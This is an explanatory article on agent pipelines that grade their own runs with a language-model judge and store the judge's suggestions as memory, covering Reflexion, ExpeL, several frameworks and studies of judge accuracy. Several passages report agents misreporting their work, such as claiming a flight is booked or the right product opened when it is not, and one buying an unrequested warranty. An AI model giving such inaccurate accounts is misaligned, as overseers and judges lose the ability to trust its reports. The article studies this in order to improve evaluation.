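# Self-evaluating long-term memory in multi-agent pipelines: how a language-model judge scores runs and feeds suggestions into later ones

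## What does it mean for agents to learn from runs they have judged themselves?

Self-evaluating long-term memory is a way to improve AI agents without retraining the language model they run on. When the agents finish a task, a language model grades the result and suggests improvements. The system saves these suggestions and adds them to the prompts for later tasks. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change, so anything the system learns is in the saved text, which is usually plain English that a person can read and edit.

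An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. At each step the model receives text (the task, the history so far, the result of its last action) and produces the next action. Developers often combine several agents with different roles into a pipeline, where for instance one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third edits the output. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, cover single agents and pipelines with one formula. Agent i chooses its action at step t as

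aₜ = πᵢ(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where Q is the task, oₜ is what the agent can see at that moment, and mₜ is whatever the system has fetched from memory. The policy πᵢ turns these into an action, with the language model doing the work inside it. In a system that learns only through stored text, πᵢ stays fixed, and the lessons of earlier tasks can reach a later one only through mₜ.

A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full record of that run, including messages, actions, tool results and final output. A judge is a language model that evaluates a run or its output, usually against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists judges alongside two alternatives, human reviewers and code that checks the result. A judge can evaluate open-ended work with many acceptable answers, which is hard for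 code. But it can also give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders.

In an example from the same guide, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the closing message could mark the run as a success when there is no reservation, which would be a false pass.

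### The loop in five steps

Suppose a pipeline writes short briefings on companies, with one agent researching and another writing.

1. The agents carry out the task, and the system records the trajectory.
2. A judge scores the run against a rubric. Say it gives 6 out of 10, because the briefing quotes revenue figures without their year.
3. The judge, or a separate call to a model, turns the complaint into advice: give the fiscal year with every revenue figure. Advice that the judge proposes is a suggestion. Once the system keeps it for later runs it is a lesson, and so is a rule that a model draws directly from trajectories.
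4. The system writes the lesson to a memory store, a file or database that persists between runs. It may merge the lesson with a similar one or delete an older one that conflicts with it.
5. When a request for another briefing arrives, the system selects the stored lessons that look relevant and puts them into the agents' prompts. This selection is retrieval.

CrewAI, an open-source framework for building pipelines, has offered developers a version of this loop ready-made.

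The last three steps correspond to what Hu and colleagues call the formation, evolution and retrieval of memory. Systems perform these steps at different times. For example, some retrieve memories once, when the task begins, while others retrieve them throughout the run.

*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents can store procedures, defines a stored memory as m = B(τ, r), where a builder B takes a trajectory τ and a score r. The score is r = R(env, s_T, τ), a function of the environment, its final state s_T and the trajectory, so the builder's input includes a measurement of what happened. A self-judging system replaces R with a model's reading of the trajectory, and the calculation may no longer include the environment. If r is then wrong, the builder can record a failed run as good practice. Later updates to the store might correct the mistake, but they depend on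 feedback from later runs, and in a fully self-judged system the same judge supplies that feedback.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes organisational deployments in which all agents share one memory, so what one agent learns becomes available to all the others. This sharing widens the effect of each lesson, good or bad.

### Retries, facts and weights

Researchers use the term "agent memory" for quite different things, as Hu and colleagues complain, and some of those things closely resemble the loop above.

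Learning from self-judged runs is most similar to retrying, in which an agent drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The criticism has no further use once the task is over. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls this "intra-test-time" evolution, meaning improvement tied to the task at hand. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) distinguishes it from "inter-episode" methods, which accumulate experience over completed tasks and apply it to new ones. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because a system can restart the same task several times and carry notes between attempts. Each attempt is a separate run, but the notes only have to work for one task.

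Many memory systems store facts about users or the world, which is usually called factual memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a personal assistant that remembers a user's preferences and a trip planner that keeps track of itineraries. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) contrasts factual memory with experiential memory, which holds past trajectories and the strategies distilled from them, and lessons belong to this second kind.

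The difference between factual and experiential memory matters most when someone wants to check an entry. *Agent Zero Memory* treats factual memory as true unless its source changes, and experiential memory as something that has to be verified through use. An operator can check a customer's address by looking it up, but can check advice such as "run a second search before answering" only by seeing whether runs go better with it, which again requires someone or something to grade the runs.

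Later readers can also mistake an inferred rule for a fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and consolidates them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days are eligible for express replacement. The rule reads like company policy, and its wording doesn't show that the agent generalised it from cases.

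Training changes the model itself. Jia and colleagues call what a model holds in its weights implicit memory. Some methods keep changing the weights after deployment, and they too can use a signal the model produces itself. TTRL, which *Learning to Self-Evolve* cites, applies reinforcement learning at test time with the model's own majority answer as a stand-in for the reward. However, nobody can read what the model has learned from its weights. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave practical reasons for preferring text. Fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model worse at other things, and outsiders have no access to the weights of many of the best models. Users can also inspect stored text and delete the harmful parts. Text can move between models as well, and Fang and colleagues found that a memory built with a stronger model improved a weaker one. But every lesson stored as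 text takes up room in the prompt and works only if the model follows it.

### Reflexion: notes for the next attempt

Much of the loop's design goes back to two papers from 2023. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed "verbal reinforcement learning". An Actor attempts a task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. A third model, called Self-Reflection, reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong, which is added to the Actor's prompt when it tries the same task again. The memory held only the last one to three reflections, because more might not have fitted into the prompt.

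One example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, searched for the lamp in the wrong order, tried twice to use it without effect, and failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It did so on the second attempt and succeeded.

The success signal varied by task:

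- On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, it was an exact match with the answer key.
- ALFWorld reports only whether a chore is complete, so Shinn's team added a hand-written rule for spotting a stuck agent: reflect if the same action keeps drawing the same response for more than three cycles, or if the attempt passes 30 actions. In a variant, a language model made that call.
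- For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests for its own code and ran them.

With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, an improvement of 22 percentage points over the baseline. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, Reflexion reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The baselines on HotPotQA also retried the questions they had failed and solved none of them, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain there. Written reflections added 8 points over showing the agent only its most recent trajectory, so the record of the last attempt alone doesn't explain the gain either. The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online store. Shinn's team stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

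### ExpeL: insights for new tasks

Zhao and colleagues wanted memory that would carry over to new situations. A note that the lamp is on desk 1, for example, doesn't help in another room. They compared their agent to a student who works through practice problems and then takes an exam with one attempt per question.

In the practice phase, the agent tried each training task with up to three Reflexion-style retries, and every trajectory went into a pool. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and maintained a list of general insights, which it could add to, edit, or vote up or down. Each new insight started with a count of two and was removed if its count reached zero. In the exam phase, the prompt contained the whole list and the successful trajectories from the most similar practice tasks.

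ExpeL stored insights and worked examples, and used the benchmarks' own scoring to decide which runs had succeeded. It answered 39% of HotpotQA questions correctly, against 28% for ReAct, the same kind of agent without the memory. On ALFWorld it completed 59% of the chores, against 40% for ReAct. Reflexion needed three retries to reach 40% on HotpotQA and 54% on ALFWorld. Zhao's team also had GPT-4 adapt the HotpotQA insights to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, using a few FEVER examples. The agent scored 70% there, against 63% without the insights. The test sets were small (100 questions for HotpotQA, 134 chores for ALFWorld), but the HotpotQA and ALFWorld gaps over ReAct are large compared with the standard errors, which were under two points.

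In a side experiment in the paper, GPT-4 also received the agent's own reflections as material for writing insights. The agent's HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, about the same as with no memory. The paper suggests this may be because the reflections sometimes contained hallucinations, which then misled GPT-4 when it wrote the insights.

Both papers used models that are long out of date, and later work has surpassed their results. On ALFWorld's test tasks, Fang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 42% without memory to 78% with it. This result isn't directly comparable with ExpeL's, because the model and test split differ and the memory came from "gold" trajectories, which were already known to be correct. But *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses Reflexion's design as a component, with an evaluator, a reflection step and a memory of at most three entries.

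### When no test supplies the score

Nearly all of these gains relied on an answer key, a simulator or running code. Shinn and colleagues also tested reflection without such a check. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method, with self-written tests and reflection, solved 68%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, fewer than GPT-4 alone. They suggest that the agent could not tell whether its current program was right, so it kept editing and broke programs that had worked. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, so its true size is uncertain.

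On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's self-written tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4 on MBPP (77% against 80%). Shinn's team blame the false passes, since an agent stops working once it believes it has finished. That probably explains part of the result, but the Rust version of MBPP had about the same rate of false passes, and Reflexion still gained more than 4 points on it. Of the Python MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct.

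Unit tests can check code by running it, but much of the work people would give a pipeline, such as a market report or a reply to an annoyed customer, has no equivalent test. Anthropic notes that even experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive. For such work, a language-model judge's score is often the only one available. That score determines which lessons enter memory, and those lessons shape later runs that the same judge will grade. Does a memory built this way still make agents better at the task?

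## How have agent frameworks built the loop?

An agent framework is a software library that supplies the common parts of an agent system, so developers only have to describe the agents and their tasks. The designers of a framework with self-judged memory have to decide what the judge reads, what the system keeps from the judge's reply, and how the system matches a new task to similar earlier ones. CrewAI's first long-term memory, which was replaced in early 2026, is a useful example because the framework graded each result and stored the judge's suggestions automatically.

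### CrewAI's original evaluator

CrewAI calls a pipeline a crew. Each agent in a crew receives a task with a written description and a statement of the expected output. CrewAI graded each agent's work when the agent finished its task, so a crew of three agents with one task each received three grades but no grade for the whole run.

*fix* (OpenClaw, 2026), a patch for a bug in this step, quotes the lines that did the grading. The first, `TaskEvaluator(self.agent)`, builds the judge from the agent that has just finished. The second, `evaluate(self.task, output.text)`, gives the judge the task and the text of the result. Neither line names another model, so the judge apparently ran on the same model as the agent whose work it graded. If so, a developer who chose a cheap model for the writing agent would also have had that agent's work graded by the cheap model.

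The second line also limits what the judge could check. The judge could compare the result with the description and the expected output, but the call passes on no tool results or earlier messages. If a researcher reported that a company's revenue had grown by 12%, the judge could tell whether the sentence was clear and whether the task required it, but couldn't check the figure against the web page it came from.

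The judge's reply had to fit a fixed structure called TaskEvaluation, which held a quality score, suggestions for doing similar tasks better, and any entities mentioned in the output, such as companies or people, which went to a separate memory. Language models sometimes fail to produce the structure a program expects, and CrewAI's check for this failure was in code that could never run. Users got an obscure error about a missing "quality" attribute, and the framework saved no lesson from that task. OpenClaw's patch catches the failure properly and logs it at "debug" level, which developers often leave switched off. With or without the patch, a crew whose judge kept giving unreadable replies could run for weeks without saving any lessons, and its developer might not notice.

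When the framework could read the reply, it saved a record in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. In a question on CrewAI's forum, *Long term memory [score]*, a developer who had opened the database listed its five columns (a row number, the task description, metadata, a date and a score) and asked who was producing the score and whether the agent was grading itself. CrewAI's own test of the feature saves a record with a quality of 0.5 and reads the same number back as the score, so the score column holds the evaluator's grade.

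The same developer asked whether the table could store a task's output. The saved record in CrewAI's test has the agent's role and the expected output, but no field for what the agent wrote. Someone who later read the suggestion "cite a source for each figure" would have had to find the original text elsewhere to see whether the complaint was fair.

Before a later task, the framework searched the table using the text of the task description. The description probably had to match exactly, because the table has no column for embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs compare to find texts with similar meanings. CrewAI's test doesn't confirm this, because it searches for the same words it saved and would pass either way. If so, rewording a task would have hidden every lesson from its earlier runs.

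The search takes a limit called `latest_n`, whose name suggests it returned the most recent records first. The test sets the limit to five, but we don't know how many records a real crew received. The search applies no minimum score. That is reasonable for suggestions, since there is probably more to learn from a task graded 3 out of 10 than from one graded 9. But it also means that if the judge had misunderstood a task, its bad suggestions were as likely to be retrieved as any others.

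According to *Chapter 7*, a third-party tutorial on the old version, long-term memory let a crew improve over time based on its past performance. For that to happen, the lookup results had to reach the agent's prompt.

### A market brief over two runs

Suppose a crew produces a one-page brief on the copper market every Monday. A researcher collects prices and news, a writer turns the notes into a brief, and a reviewer corrects it. On 5 January the writer reports in the draft that copper rose 3% but doesn't give the starting date. The judge gives the draft 6 out of 10 and makes two suggestions, and the framework adds a row to the table. The example below uses CrewAI's columns with fictional contents.

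| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| id | 2 |
| task_description | Write a one-page brief on this week's copper market from the research notes. |
| metadata | agent: Writer; expected output: a one-page brief for commodity buyers; quality: 6; suggestions: "Give the period for every price change" and "Open with the week's largest price move" |
| datetime | 5 January 2026, 09:14 |
| score | 6 |

On 12 January the writer's task has the same description, so the lookup finds this row. The writer's prompt had contained only the task. If the framework puts the suggestions after the task description, the prompt now looks something like this (the layout and heading are fictional too):

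> Write a one-page brief on this week's copper market from the research notes.
>
> Advice from earlier runs:
> - Give the period for every price change.
> - Open with the week's largest price move.

The writer gives the period this time, and the judge raises the score to 8. The judge also makes new suggestions, because a model that has to fill in a list of suggestions will usually find some. On 19 January the prompt may contain the advice from both rows, including any the writer already follows.

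Suppose the developer had written "for the week of 5 January" into the description. The next description would have "12 January" instead, and if the lookup needed identical text, it would find nothing. The crew would keep grading its work and filling the table, but the writer would never see a lesson. The developer could avoid this by leaving out the date, but only if they knew how the lookup worked.

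Separate judges score the researcher and the reviewer, which can give credit to the wrong agent. Suppose the researcher's notes label one price in pounds as dollars. The researcher's judge gives the tidy list of prices a 9. The reviewer then catches the mistake and corrects the brief, and the reviewer's judge rewards the improvement. The evidence that the researcher mixes up currencies is in the reviewer's output, but the researcher's row in the table still contains a 9 and perhaps a suggestion about formatting.

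### PraisonAI and VersionHQ

PraisonAI, another agent framework, also scores an agent's work after each task if the developer turns on quality checking. It saves any output that scores above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so later agents get examples to imitate instead of advice to follow. This is a little like ExpeL, whose agents received successful trajectories in their exam phase, but PraisonAI keeps the finished work rather than the steps that led to it.

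The default score has four weighted parts:

q = 0.4T + 0.3C + 0.2R + 0.1I

T is task completion, which covers the expected format and stated requirements. C is content quality, meaning grammar, flow and suitable length. R is relevance, and I is creativity or insight. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a copper brief with the right format, good prose and no digressions scores 0.9 and goes into memory even if it has no insight.

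Accuracy has no weight of its own among the formula's four parts, though the same PraisonAI documentation lists it (correct facts, sound reasoning, right calculations) among the things that quality checking evaluates. A judge might count errors under task completion. If it doesn't, a well-written brief with the wrong inventory figures can score 0.9 and become the example for the next brief.

Because of the 0.7 threshold, a crew whose briefs always score 0.65 stores nothing and gets no help, although it needs help more than a crew that scores 0.9. CrewAI's design would have kept suggestions from all of the 0.65 briefs. Examples do have the advantage of showing an agent what good work looks like when the judge couldn't have put it into a rule. But an agent that copies a stored brief can also copy its faults, and the stored score doesn't identify which parts of the brief raised it.

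PraisonAI lets developers change the threshold or replace the scorer with their own function, such as one that looks for certain keywords. They can also factor quality into search results and have the score decrease with age. PraisonAI's *build_context_for_task* retrieves relevant memories and combines them into a single block of text, with a default limit of three items.

PraisonAI's documentation also has a sample program for "iterative quality improvement", which is meant to put earlier high-quality work into new tasks. It would include only the first 100 characters of each example, about one sentence, so an agent could learn little beyond how an article opens. The program also looks for examples only when the current topic already has a score from an earlier attempt. Because it covers three different topics once each, it grades and stores the articles but never retrieves an example.

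VersionHQ is a third framework with a built-in judge, and its grades are more detailed. In its *Evaluation*, the developer names the criteria, and an evaluating agent returns a score from 0 to 1 and a suggestion for each. The framework then calculates a weighted average of the scores and summarises the suggestions. In its example, the task is to research a topic for teaching maths to a six-year-old, and the output gets 0.56 for uniqueness and 0.70 for audience fit, which average to 0.63.

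Scoring each criterion separately makes a suggestion easier to check. If the advice under "audience fit" is to use shorter words, a developer can see whether the audience-fit score rises when the agent follows it. With a single overall score, an improvement on one criterion can hide a decline on another. VersionHQ also records which agent evaluated the work, so a developer can at least find out whether an agent graded its own.

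But VersionHQ attaches all of this to the output of the task it has just graded, and its documentation describes no step that passes the suggestions to later runs. To complete the loop, a developer would have to build a way to store the suggestions and retrieve them.

### CrewAI's move from grades to facts

CrewAI probably replaced its old evaluator between 4 February 2026, when OpenClaw's patch was still repairing it, and 28 March, the date of a public copy of CrewAI's code that contains the company's own description of the change. The rewrite merged separate short-term, long-term, entity and external memories into one.

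CrewAI explains why it designed its own memory system in *How we built Cognitive Memory for Agentic Systems*. Its main complaint is that systems which store everything and retrieve whatever looks similar fill prompts with irrelevant text and let outdated information spoil new runs. An agent that learns one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday remembers both. CrewAI also objects that such systems return results without checking whether they are good enough to act on.

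It doesn't mention the old evaluator or the reliability of its scores, so it gives no evidence that poor grading led to the rewrite. The problem of contradictory memories does apply to a table that gains a row after every task. In the copper example, the writer could receive a suggestion to add more background from one row and a suggestion to cut it from a later row.

The new system works as follows, according to CrewAI's *Memory*, its documentation, and *CrewAI Memory*, an independent review of the code from May 2026.

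1. When an agent finishes a task, the framework bundles together the task description, the agent's role, the expected output and the final output.
2. A language model breaks the bundle into separate statements. A paragraph about choosing a database, for example, might yield one statement about the recommended product, another about its monthly cost and a third about where the law requires the data to stay.
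3. The model files each statement in a tree of topics and rates its importance from 0 to 1.
4. The framework looks for similar statements already in the store. If the similarity is above 0.85 (the default), a model decides whether to keep, update or delete the old statement and whether to add the new one.
5. Before the next task, the framework searches the store with the new task description, ranks the results by similarity, recency and importance, and adds the best ones to the prompt. Agents can also search the store or save something to it while they work.

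CrewAI calls step 4 consolidation. In its example, a stored record states that a company uses PostgreSQL for its user database, and new information shows that the company has moved to MySQL. The model updates the old record and notes the move, so a later agent doesn't find two conflicting answers. Breaking text into small statements lets the model correct the one about the database without changing the one about its cost.

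The search in step 5 compares meanings, so two task descriptions no longer have to be identical to match. A new date in the description of the copper brief wouldn't prevent the search from finding what the crew had stored.

The stored content would be different, though. After the first run, the memory might contain the copper price on 5 January and the level of warehouse stocks, which the researcher could use a week later to report what had changed. It would not contain the advice to give the period for every price change, because the automatic process no longer includes a judge that suggests improvements. CrewAI thus moved from experiential memory towards factual memory.

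A model still assigns each statement a number, but for importance rather than quality. An invented figure for warehouse stocks could get a high rating because it would be very important if it were true. *CrewAI Memory* points out that a language model decides what to extract, how to file it and what to merge, with little independent checking of whether the result is true or useful. The framework also doesn't keep the source material with each statement, which makes a doubtful entry hard to trace. So a "fact" in this system is something an agent wrote in its output, and it may be wrong. Under the old design, an invented figure could affect the long-term memory only through the judge's suggestions about it, but now the figure itself can appear in next week's prompt as background.

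CrewAI kept a way to learn from criticism, but a person supplies the criticism. A developer can mark a workflow step for human feedback and turn learning on. When that step produces a draft, the framework retrieves earlier lessons, and a model uses them to revise the draft before the reviewer sees it. If the reviewer comments on the draft instead of simply approving it, a model reads the draft and the comments and stores only lessons that would apply to other cases.

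In the copper crew, an editor might comment, "3% since when? Always give the period." The model would turn this into a lesson, and the following Monday it would add the missing time period before the editor opened the draft. CrewAI describes a reviewer who used to rewrite every draft and now only has to approve each one, but the company gives no measurements.

A human editor has information that the writer's model lacks, such as what readers complained about last week. This makes the editor's criticism more valuable, but every lesson takes someone's time. The editor's judgement reaches the memory only through the model's interpretation of it. If the editor asks for a shorter introduction because there was little news that week, the model has to treat this as a remark about one brief and not a rule for all of them. If the editor begins to approve everything, the system responds the same way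 whether the drafts are now good or the editor has stopped reading them closely.

### Anthropic's Outcomes and Dreaming

Anthropic has built grading and learning as separate features of Claude Managed Agents, its platform for running agents. Outcomes grades an agent's work during a run, and Dreaming reorganises memory between runs. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced both in May.

With Outcomes, a developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader compares the agent's output with it. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can see at one time), so it doesn't read the agent's reasoning. If the work falls short, the grader explains what needs to change and the agent tries again. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from* reports that the agent gets up to three revisions by default and 20 at most. Its example of an easily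 checked criterion is that a data file has a price column containing numbers. Anthropic says the feature also works for more subjective qualities, such as whether a text sounds like a particular brand.

The grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so an argument that led the agent to a wrong figure can't sway the grader. The grader has a separate context window, but Anthropic doesn't say that it runs on a different model. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may judge the same wrong figure plausible for the same reasons.

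Anthropic claims that agents succeeded more often with Outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, by as much as 10 points, and that the hardest tasks benefited most. In its internal benchmarks for producing files, it reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many tasks it used or how it decided that a task had succeeded. The second omission is more serious, because an agent that revises its work until a grader accepts it will naturally do well if a similar grader also judges the final result.

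Even if the figures are right, they measure retries within a run, so they don't show whether memory helps. Suppose the copper crew's rubric requires a time period for every price change, and the writer omits one on 5 January. The grader will send the draft back and the writer will fix it. Unless something else records the lesson, the writer can make the same mistake on 12 January and need another second pass. Readers get a correct brief each time, but the developer pays for the extra pass whenever the mistake recurs.

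Dreaming, Anthropic's method for carrying lessons into later sessions, runs on a schedule, separately from the agents' work. According to The Decoder, it reads an existing memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, better organised store without duplicates or outdated entries. The original stays intact, so developers can go back to it if the new version is worse. They can also choose between automatic updates and reviewing the changes first. Anthropic released Dreaming as a research preview that developers must request access to, while Outcomes went into public beta.

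CrewAI's old evaluator wrote its suggestions after seeing a single result. Dreaming can compare many sessions, so one odd run is less likely to produce a general rule. Anthropic says Dreaming can find patterns that no single agent would notice, including recurring mistakes, preferences shared across a team, and workflows that several agents have arrived at. But if ten agents have settled on the same workflow, it may be a good one, or they may all be running on the same model and have the same bad habit. Dreaming would need data on how the runs turned out to tell the difference.

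The evidence for Dreaming is thinner than the evidence for Outcomes. Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that uses agents for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests when its agents could remember things like workarounds for particular file types. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate must have been below about 17%. The agents usually failed at these tasks, so a few notes about file types might make a large difference. We shouldn't expect a similar gain from agents that already succeed most of the time. Anthropic also doesn't separate the effect of Dreaming from the effect of having a memory at all.

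Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the grades from Outcomes feed the memory that Dreaming builds. It presents the two as parts of one release and says that teams use them to build agents that check their own work and learn across sessions, but it describes no step in which a score decides what Dreaming keeps. It also doesn't say whether the sessions that Dreaming reads include the grader's comments. If they do, Dreaming could detect that the grader returns the copper brief every Monday for the same reason, and write a lesson about it.

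It does describe a product that passes information the other way, from memory to the grader. Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, uses Outcomes to score each draft against Every's editorial principles and the user's voice, both drawn from memory. Users see only the drafts that pass. If the stored description of a user's voice is wrong, the grader will reject drafts that sound like the user and approve ones that don't.

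## How far can the judge's score be trusted?

In roughly 80% to 90% of runs, the better language-model judges agree with people about whether an agent succeeded. That figure is not enough to assess a self-judged memory, because it combines two kinds of error with different effects. A false pass can add a bad example to the memory, while a false fail discards good work or produces unneeded advice. Judges differ a lot in which of these errors they make, and the damage also depends on how often the agents succeed.

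### What the judge can see

A judge can read the final output alone, the whole trajectory, or the state of the environment after the run. In the flight-booking example, these would be the closing message, a record that might include an error from the booking tool, and the reservations database.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a judge gains from reading the trajectory. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handled refund requests correctly. A program then copied these runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as paying a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the matching correct runs just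 as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. CrewAI's old evaluator received only the task and the output text, so it couldn't have detected such faults either.

When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 false promises that the program had added to the reply, even though it could read the reply too. When the model could still see every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between how often it flagged runs with hidden faults and how often it flagged correct ones fell from 100 percentage points to 69. All the runs followed a short fixed script, so a judge would probably do worse on messier work.

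Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make it more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents that operate phones. GPT-5-mini judged 91.2% of runs correctly from 16 screenshots, but 86.6% from 192 smaller ones that cost about the same to process.

### What the judge can return

A judge can return pass or fail, a number, or a separate verdict on each criterion. A number is often no more informative than a pass. Suppose a judge gives the copper brief 7 out of 10 for overall quality, and the rubric doesn't define how a 7 differs from a 6 or an 8. The score then depends on the judge's own tendencies, and another model might give the same brief a 5. Two briefs may also get a 7 for different reasons, one because the prose is dull and the other because a price is wrong, so the writer can't tell from the number how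 to reach an 8.

A judge's scores can still rank work correctly if the task has a clear standard and the same judge grades everything. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code patches from 0 to 10. Under the best conditions, the ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed. But a developer can't set the threshold for keeping a run from a good ranking alone, and a market brief has no tests to define the standard.

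Judging each criterion separately, as VersionHQ does, requires someone to write the criteria. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that when a language model writes them, it invents requirements the user never stated and penalizes one early mistake under several criteria. If it writes the rubric and grades the run in the same step, it also tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Their judge therefore writes its rubric from the task alone, before it reads the run.

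That judge returns a process score and an outcome. The process score is the share of available points earned, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. A memory system that stored only the outcome might wrongly attribute the failure to a bad search.

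Judges can be quite accurate on single criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that must respect a user's preferences, compared a judge with human annotators on 100 runs and found 95.7% agreement per criterion. But small errors add up when a run must meet every criterion to pass. If a task had five criteria and the errors were independent, the judge would get all five right only about 80% of the time.

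### How judges compare with people

Precision is the share of the runs a judge passes that really succeeded. Recall is the share of successful runs that it passes.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs in which agents used websites for jobs such as shopping, posting in forums and updating IT records. Experts marked each run as a success or a failure. On a subset marked by two experts, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. Twelve judges graded the same runs. GPT-4o had the highest precision, as 69.8% of the runs it passed had succeeded, and it passed 83.1% of the successful runs. Another judge rated runs from 1 to 5 and passed those rated 4 or higher, of which 52.5% had succeeded.

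The judge gave some false passes because it relied on the agent's account of its own work. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the wrong product but wrote in its reasoning that it had the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge credited it with a purchase although it had only added the cereal to the basket. A judge that reads the trajectory for evidence can therefore repeat the agent's mistakes, which is a reason to hide the agent's reasoning from it, as Anthropic's Outcomes does.

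Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge. It lists what the task requires, picks out the screenshots that matter, and uses them and the record of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's final answer. They tested it on six agents and 300 tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. The judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, which does read the final answer, agreed with people on 78.7% using the same model.

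WebJudge raised precision to 82.0% on the AgentRewardBench runs, partly by being strict. In one part of that benchmark, experts found that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of the tasks, while WebJudge put the figure at 33.3%.

Later judges show the same pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results for newer judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, 32% of which were successful. The generative judges, which are ordinary language models that write out a verdict, had precision of 77% to 89% and recall of 35% to 65%, so they rejected at least a third of the successful runs. They had no screenshots, which may account for some of the rejections.

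Rosset and colleagues tested the effect of running an old judge on a newer model. They used 140 runs labeled by in-house experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. The table shows the percentage of failed runs that each judge passed and the percentage of successful runs that it rejected.

| Judge | Model | Failures passed, in-house | Successes rejected, in-house | Failures passed, outside | Successes rejected, outside |
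|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With GPT-5.2, both older judges passed failed runs much less often but rejected successful ones more often. The Universal Verifier, Rosset's own design, did better with the same model. It matches screenshots to each criterion separately and makes an extra pass for side effects, such as a warranty the agent bought without being asked. An expert tuned it over 32 experiments, apparently using the in-house runs, so its results on the outside runs are the fairer test.

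The human labels aren't perfect either. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues think the verifier had found failures that the annotators missed. That is plausible, but a confident explanation might also persuade people when it is wrong. Rosset's team also re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures under its own definition. Some of the disagreement between judges and people is therefore about what counts as finishing the task.

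Wang and colleagues ran a larger recent comparison covering 931 phone runs, six judge setups and five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The simplest judge, which got the task, the actions and a sample of screenshots, did best with three of the five models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so a more elaborate procedure doesn't guarantee a better judge. Human annotators agreed with one another on 88.4% of these runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges had little room to improve on this measure. On the hardest runs, one judging model tended to pass failed runs and another tended to reject successful ones, so two judges with similar accuracy could add quite different lessons to a memory.

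### Why a judge gets less reliable when agents mostly fail

Suppose the agents complete 100 runs, of which 40 succeed, and the judge passes 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. It then passes 36 successes and 18 failures, so a third of the runs it passes are failures.

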